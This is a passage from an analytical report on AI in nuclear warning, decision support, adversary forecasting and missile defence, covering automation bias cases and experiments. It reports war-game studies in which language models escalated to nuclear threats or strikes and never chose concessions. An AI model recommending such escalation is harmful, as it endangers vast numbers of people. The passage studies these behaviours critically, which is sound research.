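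The comparison should report missed launches and false alarms together, since either number can look good by itself. It should also measure how often the model makes the same mistake on both feeds. By the statistical rule described earlier, if the model repeated none of 300 false alarms on the other feed, there would be 95% confidence that it repeats fewer than 1 in 100. The Space Force handles thousands of potential incidents a month, so it could perhaps collect 300 false alarms fairly quickly if it counted ordinary false tracks as well as the rare alarms that reach senior officers.

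Running AI alongside the existing warning system could show within a year or two whether it handles everyday launches better, but not how it would handle an attack. To test that, testers could replay the errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983 at the points where they entered the system. They could also add simulated attacks created by a team that had no part in the training data, including some with missile types the model had never seen. A program that failed these tests might still be useful for sorting ordinary launches, but commanders would have no good reason to let it confirm an attack.

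## Do humans still decide when AI advises them?

The American promise that a human will always decide concerns formal authority, the right to order a nuclear strike. To reject bad advice, a person also needs to understand its basis and have enough time and standing to say no. An officer who doubts a warning but can't delay the president's conference lacks that standing, while a president who hears a one-line summary has it but may not understand where the summary came from.

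Air-defence crews have worked under a similar promise for decades. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the US Army's Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the law required "positive human control" of the system, but nobody clearly defined the phrase. In practice, he writes, it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

A person advised by AI can fail in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

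### The *Vincennes*: correct data, wrong report

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, had recorded it climbing the whole time.

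The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The first mistake involved the coded radio signals that aircraft send to identify themselves. An operator selected the airliner on the screen, but for almost 90 seconds left the equipment set to receive signals from the area around the airport where the airliner had taken off. Military aircraft also used that airport, and one on the ground probably sent the signal that the operator took for an F-14's.

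Another crew member then began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although that crew member's own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is coming may unconsciously misread the data to fit. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on and later said, "I had no reason to doubt them." The console directly ahead of the adviser would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but the adviser did not look at it.

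The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and spent much of it on the gunboats and a faulty gun. The large screens in the command centre could not show altitude in real time. A senior commander elsewhere approved the shot but had no usable live data link to check it, so two people with formal authority relied on the same misread screen.

Aegis supplied correct data, the crew misreported it, and their superiors believed them. This was not automation bias, since the crew did not follow the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats it as the opposite, a case in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. That is not quite right, because Aegis was never meant to identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff,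 wrote in endorsing the investigation that this remained a human judgement.

Parts of this case closely resemble a nuclear warning. The captain had only minutes to decide, expected an attack because of recent intelligence, and depended on spoken summaries. A president would have more advisers and two kinds of sensor, but also far more at stake. The case gives some support to using AI in the command centre, because software that compared the spoken reports with the radar data could have caught the mistake. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

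### Patriot: crews trained to trust

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews followed the system's computer and shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. The computer classifies what Patriot's radar detects. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

In the first case, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Its classification criteria were too broad, and the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the pilot. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.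 If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, compared with about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With so many flights, even a very low error rate could lead to disaster, as with the missile warnings discussed earlier. The board also found that Patriot had stopped at least eight of the nine missiles, and probably all of them. The crews' trust in the system served them well against missiles but was dangerous when so many friendly aircraft were flying.

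After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted to check again before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed when radar interference created a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

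American nuclear missiles have no automatic mode like this, so the two cases are better evidence about warning crews and the officers who brief them, and neither shows that a president would approve a launch by accident. A person who approves a step has to know what the software will do next, and the officer at battalion headquarters either did not know or had forgotten.

### What the experiments measured

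Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on the problem, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They showed pictures of military aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

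People who knew the least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after it advised them. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about a technology become overconfident about it, then learn its limits as they find out more.

But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better at measuring reliance on AI than over-reliance.

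Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so these figures understate the risk when the AI is wrong. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

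This is encouraging. The researchers suggest that military training may explain it, but they could not show that it does. The public sample also dated from 2022 and came from several countries. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In nuclear warning, that would include missing a real attack.

Identifying an aircraft by its wings and tail, as the cadets did, is somewhat like a warning officer's task of judging a heat signal, but much less like a president's decision. The pictures had right answers, nobody would die if the cadets got them wrong, and the AI's advice was a single word. Language models can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations, partly by inventing justifications for them, according to CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*. Researchers can make the tools more realistic, as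 *Black Box Warfare* (2026) did with a close replica of an AI targeting system, but they can't reproduce the fear of a nuclear attack.

AI Frontiers gives a different reason for optimism about presidents, arguing that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to follow a machine's advice against it. This is plausible when a leader knows that the advice comes from AI and disagrees with it. But self-confidence doesn't protect a leader from a misleading summary that they have no reason to question.

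Somebody else may also have made part of the decision before the operator sees anything. Journalists reported that Israeli officers using Lavender, an AI system that generated targets in Gaza, had only seconds to check each one. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training the operators better would have changed little, because the important choice was the commanders' threshold. In nuclear warning, too, whoever sets the threshold for an alert has some control over what the president hears.

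### Who gets the saved minutes?

Christopher Ford, a former senior American arms-control official, makes the best case that AI could give a president more control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), he points out that a president under attack who wanted to spare certain targets could hardly get a new plan in the few minutes available. AI might produce one in time and estimate the civilian deaths, which would let the president exercise more moral judgement than the present system allows.

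Critics expect the time people have to decide to disappear. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how AI decision-support tools let states speed up targeting and "compress the decision loop". Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

Figures that Ford quotes from conventional war support the critics. An operator using the Pentagon's Project Maven could reportedly approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. The average time for each target therefore fell from two minutes to 45 seconds, and the time saved was used to approve more targets. But a president facing an attack has one main decision to make rather than a queue of targets, so the time saved need not be spent on more decisions.

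In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, the president starts weighing the options ten minutes after launch and must choose by minute 17. Suppose AI saves three of the six minutes that staff spend assembling the conference and briefing the president. This is a generous assumption, since much of that time goes on getting people to the telephone. The table shows what could happen to the three minutes saved.

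| Who gets the three minutes | President starts weighing options | Choice due | President's time | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | Minute 10 | Minute 17 | 7 minutes | None |
| The president | Minute 7 | Minute 17 | 10 minutes | The first three minutes come before any radar evidence |
| The warning crew | Minute 10 | Minute 17 | 7 minutes | The crew has six minutes to assess the alarm instead of three |
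| The planners | Minute 10 | Minute 17 | 7 minutes | The president has more options to compare |
| The launch crews | Minute 7 | Minute 14 | 7 minutes | Missiles leave earlier, but radar may still be collecting evidence at the deadline |
| The attacker, whose missiles arrive three minutes sooner | Minute 7 | Minute 14 | 7 minutes | Without AI, the president would have four minutes |

Supporters are right that the president could gain time, and the last row is their strongest case. If an opponent's missiles fly faster or start closer, AI might be needed just to preserve the seven minutes. However, a commander could instead give the time gained to the launch crews and justify this as a sensible safety margin. The president would then have less evidence and no extra time to consider it.

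Even if the president got all three minutes, they would be the least informative ones, because only satellites would have detected anything by then. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came early and were dropped after further discussion. Three more minutes to consider a doubtful alarm might strengthen the president's first impression instead of correcting it. It seems better to give the time to the warning crew, who could use it to check the sensors.

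Procedures, rather than software, would have to ensure that the president gets any time AI saves. STRATCOM could base the president's deadline on when the warheads will arrive, and forbid staff to ask for a decision sooner just because the briefing finished early. Exercises could then show whether the person playing the president had longer to think.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Showing uncertainty can change what people do. In the West Point experiment, some advisers were labelled as extensively tested and trained, and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was labelled as tested and 4.6% when it was labelled as still in testing, while comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the advice was no more accurate with the better label, so the cadets' caution shows that they read the labels without showing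 that the labels helped them get the right answer.

Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study that also found that trust in military AI varies with the information on the screen. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A warning display should therefore probably show a percentage and make it easy to open the original sensor data.

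*A second team working without AI* could catch mistakes if it had its own data and somebody listened to it. A second ship, USS *Sides*, was watching Flight 655. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the *Vincennes* fired. If that account is right, a second team reached the correct answer but did not prevent the shooting. In a nuclear crisis, the second team would need a direct line to the conference, the right to delay it, and the ability to finish within the same few minutes. This remedy makes sense, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

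*Training with planted errors* addresses the problem that reliable machines make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If software misjudged one report in 10,000 and an officer handled 20 reports a shift, the officer would meet a mistake about once in 500 shifts. Planting one error in every ten shifts would give the officer 50 times as much practice at catching them.

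The Army tried something like this with Patriot. In a 2003 briefing, it admitted that officers' skills in tracking surrounding aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Afterwards, Hawley reports, the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley blames training that remained too short and crews that changed jobs before they became expert. Planted errors may help, but crews also need surprises they haven't rehearsed with their instructors. They should practise on a separate simulator, since a training tape in a working computer caused the false alarm of November 1979.

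*Interfaces that offer non-military options* have only indirect support. Slovic and Lin's experiment, described earlier, showed that adding an option to a list can change what people choose, though nobody in the experiment believed that missiles were on their way. Given that result, a screen that always included waiting for radar evidence or calling the other side's leader would probably make restraint easier to consider. Putting those options first might help further if leaders do lock in on early ideas.

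### The cost of ignoring good advice

All these remedies encourage people to doubt the machine, but too much doubt is also harmful. In a US Air Force experiment covered in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the best of several AI tools produced battle plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals. Commanders who routinely rejected that tool's plans would probably do worse. Hawley adds that in a mass missile attack, Patriot operators who supervise too closely could stop the system from defending them.

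The West Point study reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which suggests that rejecting correct advice is the bigger problem, but these figures are probably much too high. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions provided AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The calculation uses 516 rounds, so it appears to include almost all of these, even those where the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The study also cautions that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

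In nuclear warning, it matters which advice people ignore. The correct data on the *Vincennes* pointed towards restraint. Officers who had learned to distrust software in general might also dismiss it when it correctly identified an alarm as false. It would be safer to teach them that a serious doubt from either the software or a person is enough to hold back a high-confidence report, but that the software's confidence alone is never enough to issue one. But this rule would sometimes delay the response to a real attack.

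## Can AI predict how an adversary will respond?

In a war with a nuclear-armed opponent, a president would want to know what the other side will do next. Peters, the Heritage Foundation analyst mentioned earlier, wants Pentagon planners to use AI to estimate it. In one example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons, and a model gives these chances:

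- 68% that China responds with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan;
- 20% that it does nothing;
- 10% that it destroys the American base in Guam with a nuclear weapon;
- 2% that it strikes Hawaii with a nuclear weapon.

Peters invented the figures and wants commanders to treat such a forecast as "a single input". In a second example, China has used nuclear weapons first and the president has ordered a nuclear reply. A commander asks the model which option is most likely to end the war and which is most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear response.

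Few people would disagree with Peters that refusing AI would be irresponsible if it predicted these reactions better than humans can, but it is hard to find out whether it does.

### How such a tool would work

The tool Peters describes would need a model of Chinese decision-making, profiles of individual leaders, China's assumed objectives, an estimate of how much each side has at stake, and a list of each side's forces (the order of battle). Developers would presumably add doctrine texts, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. They could then produce percentages in two ways.

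One way to estimate how an adversary will respond is to run a simulation many times. A language model plays the Chinese leadership, is told that the Hainan base has been destroyed, and picks a response. The program runs this 1,000 times, and if 100 runs end with a nuclear strike on Guam, it reports a 10% chance of one. The other way is to ask for a forecast directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how the company Cassi AI does this for ordinary world events. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines the estimates of several models.

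A percentage from a simulation measures how often the simulator produces an outcome. After 1,000 runs, chance variation would leave the 10% uncertain by only about two points, but that margin does not measure how well the simulator predicts China's behaviour. Settings unrelated to China can also change the result. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model play eight countries in a war game. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, cut average escalation scores by 48%, and adding a short instruction to think about de-escalation cut them by 57%.

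Elbaum and Panter present this as good news, and it is for someone who wants restrained recommendations. It is a problem for a forecaster, because an American operator can make the model's output more restrained by changing a setting, but that doesn't change how leaders in Beijing would respond. The language of the prompt can matter too. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

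### Ideas, criticism and probabilities

Planners could use the tool to list more possible adversary responses, to criticise a plan, or to estimate how likely each response is. Only the last use requires accurate probabilities.

Peters's four outcomes add up to 100%, so they exclude a cyberattack, an attack on American satellites or an offer of a ceasefire. A tool that suggested one of these would have helped, even if it was wrong about much else, because an expert could judge whether the suggestion was plausible. An analyst can also check a tool's criticisms, such as that a target on the list also serves China's nuclear forces. But nobody can tell from the figure "10%" alone whether it should have been 2%.

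There is a little evidence on how inventive the models are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) let eight models reject a fixed list of options in a crisis and propose something else, which they did in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across the whole test, their alternatives mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, and rarely offered anything new. However, the researchers asked for only one recommendation, and a request for twenty possible Chinese reactions might produce more new ideas.

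### What the 95% figure measures

The best-known study of how models behave in a nuclear crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

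On every turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number that the players could not see: 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a player with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves, including threats, carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that pushed the action up to three steps higher than the player had chosen.

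In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one player reached 450 or above. That range includes two options that are threats against cities rather than strikes, and apparently also moves that reached 450 only because of an accident. Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated less extreme moves by GPT-5.2.

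The figure is a share of games, and the players had many chances to reach 450 in each game. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had a 9% chance of reaching 450, about 95% of games that long would reach it at least once.

The game also encouraged escalation. Besides the rule on territory, the briefing for one scenario told players that success required "decisive nuclear action". No humans played, so the study can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, although AI Frontiers calls a newspaper headline making that claim accurate.

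More important for Peters's proposal, no model ever chose an option that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Eight of the 30 options were of this kind, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The Cuban missile crisis ended when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A simulator built on these models would give very little weight to an ending like that, so it would reduce the range of possibilities planners consider.

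### Other war games, before and since

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models single questions instead of running long games. The models were asked to advise real nuclear-armed states in 76 crisis scenarios. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The contrast with Payne is smaller than it looks, since with a 2% chance at each of 31 decisions, nuclear weapons would be used in almost half of all games.

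The choice of model made a large difference. Of two Chinese models, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% of its answers and GLM in 23%. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A simulator that reports percentages depends on variation between runs, but that variation would have to match the real uncertainty about what leaders will do. Jensen and colleagues could not check whether it did, because they had no correct answers or human answers for comparison.

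In one test, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, since a quarter of the answers for China in a smaller check mentioned its no-first-use policy. It may also reflect how English-language writing portrays these countries, and the test could not separate the two explanations.

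Earlier studies of weaker models found broadly similar results. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, each of which controlled eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and the one without training from human feedback escalated most. The war game that Elbaum and Panter used partially repeated this one with another model. It still produced some escalation under every setting, but the nuclear actions disappeared when the model was given the de-escalation instruction.

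Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The simulated and human teams agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The simulated teams' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the model wrote out a discussion among the players or only named their actions. The simulations also did not reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

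That failure is serious for a tool that relies on leader profiles, and newer models may not have overcome it. Payne made one fictional leader cautious and intellectual and the other unpredictable and dramatic, yet each model kept its own style of play whichever leader it was playing. Payne offers this as evidence that the Cold War setting did not determine the results. It is discouraging for Peters's purpose, because if Gemini simulated a Chinese leader, its behaviour might reflect its own style more than the leader's profile.

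### Can an aggressive player be a good forecaster?

Choosing a move and predicting someone else's are different tasks. A historian who would never start a war may understand very well why others did, so a model's readiness to escalate doesn't by itself disqualify it as a forecaster. Payne's games allow a comparison, because the models had to forecast each move before choosing their own:

| Model | Games in which it reached 450 | Forecasts within 50 points of the actual move | Average error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
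|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 66% | Expected slightly too much escalation (6 points) | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 51% | Expected too much escalation (55 points) | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 59% | Expected too little escalation (43 points) | 11% |

Claude reached the nuclear threshold most often and also made the most accurate forecasts. But the standard for accuracy was loose. A forecast that confused border raids with all-out conventional war could count as accurate, because the two are only 50 points apart on Payne's scale.

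The most serious forecasting errors came when the stakes were highest. In one game with a deadline, Claude noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its words for five turns and forecast another conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike. In another, Claude wrote that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it forecast only a demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities. In the second game, Claude's written analysis was more useful than its forecast, which is a reason to value such tools more for ideas and criticism than for probabilities. A real opponent who knew that American planners relied on a model of its past behaviour could also deliberately build up a record of restraint to mislead them.

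A model's own tendencies can distort its forecasts, depending partly on how the tool works. In repeated simulation, the tool counts the moves the model makes when it plays China, so any bias towards escalation skews the forecast percentages. Asking the model for a direct forecast avoids this in principle, but GPT-5.2, the most restrained player, also overestimated the restraint of others. Payne thinks it was projecting its own reasoning onto them.

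Errors in either direction are dangerous. A tool that underestimates China's readiness to use nuclear weapons could encourage an attack that provokes China into using them. One that overestimates it could persuade a president that nuclear war is coming anyway and that striking first would be better.

### The record on ordinary questions

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. Its earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that humans led by 0.017 on the Brier score and projected that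 AI would catch up in November 2026. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Live contests answer much of that objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time.

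This is the best evidence for Peters. A planner who dismissed AI forecasts of an election or a border clash would lose useful information. But part of this success may not carry over to Hainan. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. Forecasters working on a secret military plan would have no market price to start from.

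Peters's question about what China would do if the United States attacked Hainan is also of a harder type, because it is conditional. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

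Even a correct answer to the conditional question might mislead a planner. The United States would probably attack Hainan only in a war that was already going badly, and in such a war China might use nuclear weapons whether or not the base was hit. The forecast chance of nuclear war after an attack on Hainan could therefore be high even if the attack added little to it. The planner needs to know how much the attack changes the risk, which means comparing the same war with and without the attack, and only one of those can happen. Alexander describes a plan to test AI on this kind of question in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing.

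### Why nobody can check the nuclear percentages

Forecasters earn trust through calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Suppose an AI tool puts the risk of nuclear use in a certain kind of crisis at 10%, and a human expert puts it at 2%. If the true risk is 10%, there is a 12% chance that twenty comparable crises would all pass without nuclear use (0.9 to the power of 20). If the true risk is 2%, that chance is 67%.

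Twenty peaceful endings would therefore favour the expert's lower estimate but not prove it. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would end up about 85% sure of the lower one. An observer would need about 150 comparable crises without nuclear use to be 95% confident that the risk was below 2%, because the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly three divided by the number of crises.

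There aren't twenty such cases, let alone 150. Payne points out that in 80 years of nuclear weapons, no crisis between great powers has involved nuclear use, so historians can study only crises that ended without it. Those crises also involved different leaders, weapons and stakes. Peters's second example has no precedent, because no war has included nuclear strikes by both sides.

Acting on the forecasts would further reduce the number of cases available for checking them. If a forecast 12% risk of nuclear retaliation persuades a commander to cancel the Hainan attack, nobody learns whether 12% was right. The tool could be tested only on attacks that looked safe enough to carry out.

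Testers could check the conventional part of the forecast, the 68% and the 20%, against smaller crises, but only ones that began after the model's training data ended, because that data may include the outcomes of older crises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares models' moves in a fictional dispute over Greenland with how real governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Such tests could expose a bad simulator, but a tool that is well calibrated on thousands of conventional questions could still be wrong by a factor of five about nuclear use.

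Nobody has validated human experts' estimates of nuclear risk either. Planners still have to judge that risk, because approving an attack on Hainan implies that they consider it acceptable. The lack of a track record is therefore no reason to prefer a human's estimate over an AI's, but it does mean that nobody can show that AI predicts the nuclear outcomes better than people do, as Peters's condition requires.

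If a command uses such a tool, its experts should write down their own estimates before they see the tool's, and the briefing should show results from several models and several wordings of the question instead of a single figure. Even then, models trained on much of the same text could all give the same wrong answer. A commander who would accept a 2% risk of nuclear war but not a 10% risk would be relying on a difference that no available evidence can establish, and automation bias could lead the commander to trust the number too much. It would be safer to leave the nuclear percentages out of the briefing and have the tool list the ways China might respond and the assumptions the plan depends on.

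## What AI adds to missile defence, and what follows for stability

Engineers have a better chance of finding out whether AI helps in missile defence than in predicting nuclear retaliation, because they can test whether an interceptor hits its target, whereas nobody can check how well a model predicts retaliation. Pentagon officials are also fairly willing to let machines act in missile defence without waiting for a person.

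### An interception, step by step

A long-range missile burns its engines for a few minutes, and its warhead then coasts through space for about twenty minutes before re-entering the atmosphere. The United States protects its own territory mainly with Ground-based Midcourse Defense, a system of just over 40 interceptors in Alaska and California designed to hit warheads while they coast. Aegis ships and the land-based THAAD and Patriot systems defend troops and allies, mostly against shorter-range missiles.

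*Detection* works much as it does in attack warning, with the same possible gains from AI. *Tracking* has to be far more precise than for warning, because the interceptor must collide with a small object at several kilometres a second. Collins (2026), the general who directs the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress how the agency's command network combined data from satellites and radars during Iran's missile attacks in the Middle East. This let Aegis, THAAD and Israeli systems fire at missiles beyond the range of their own radars. Collins did not credit machine learning with this, but Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, does claim a role for it. *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More*, published by the company, describes algorithms that detect threats, track them and identify the best weapon, and that improve as the company analyses data from each mission.

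*Discrimination*, telling warheads from decoys and debris, is the hardest step. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The missile's spent last stage and loose fragments travel with them. Radars can measure how an object's echo changes as it spins or wobbles, and infrared sensors can measure how warm it is. A machine-learning program can search these measurements for patterns that distinguish warheads from other objects. An attacker can respond by hiding the warhead inside a balloon.

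The clearest American example is Advanced Object Classification, new software for the large early-warning radars. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* reports that it consists of 37 algorithms, involves machine learning and needs no change to the radar hardware. Collins called a test of it in Alaska "a huge success" and said the agency would install it at all the upgraded early-warning sites, but gave no error rates. The result also doesn't show that the software helped an interceptor hit anything, because the interception in that June 2025 flight test was simulated, according to *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, an assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office.

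The agency also wants a later version with a database of objects that operators can change without going back to the developer. This would let them react quickly to a new decoy, though a hurried change could introduce errors that nobody had tested for. The same radars supply attack warning, so any change to the database also needs checking for its effect on warning.

Training data is another difficulty, because China and Russia don't share recordings of their decoys. *Safeguarding Skies*, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes a partial solution. The laboratory used data from missile threats in the Middle East to build software that generates large numbers of realistic radar signatures, which engineers can use to train and test classifiers. The laws of physics limit what the software can generate, so it should avoid impossible objects, but engineers can't tell from it which of the possible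 ones an enemy has built.

*Assigning interceptors* means deciding which interceptor to fire at which object. With ten of each, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair them, and an interceptor fired at one target may then be unable to reach another. Ordinary optimisation software can do much of this work. Collins said the agency was adding AI to help allocate weapons, especially against large attacks that arrive in waves.

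The Army has a comparable system for shorter-range defence, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* sums up its principle as "any sensor, best weapon". In an October 2025 test covered in Army Recognition's *Inside U.S. Army's Integrated Battle Command System for Air and Missile Defense*, IBCS combined data from separate sensors and assigned interceptors to two manoeuvring targets that stood in for cruise missiles. Both interceptors hit, despite simulated jamming. The test is good evidence that the network can connect the right sensor to the right launcher, but assigning interceptors to only two targets is not a hard problem.

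An officer may have to approve an interceptor's launch, but doesn't approve each object it hits. The kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that strikes the target, uses its own sensors to pick out an object as it approaches. Collins said that the Next Generation Interceptor, due in 2030, will carry several kill vehicles and be able to engage several warheads autonomously.

*Assessing the result* matters because a commander who knows that the first shot worked can save the second. A collision creates a cloud of fragments, and the radar has to detect whether the warhead is among them. The new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska can do this. AI might improve the assessment, but DOT&E reports that the agency's computer models of the debris have still not been properly validated, so engineers have a poor basis for training or testing such software.

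Overall, DOT&E judges that the homeland system has shown it can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. Flight tests and simulations have covered too few realistic decoys, jamming methods and attack sizes to support a larger claim.

### What better software can do with forty interceptors

An invented example shows why discrimination is valuable. An attacker sends 10 warheads and 30 decoys. The defender has 40 interceptors, each with a 60% chance of hitting its target, and the result of one shot doesn't affect the others.

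If the defender can't tell the objects apart, it fires one interceptor at each of the 40. Each warhead has a 40% chance of surviving, so four get through on average. With perfect discrimination, the defender fires four interceptors at each warhead. The chance that all four miss is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%, so on average about 0.26 warheads get through.

Real software would fall somewhere between. In the middle row below, it recognises nine of the ten warheads and mistakes three decoys for warheads.

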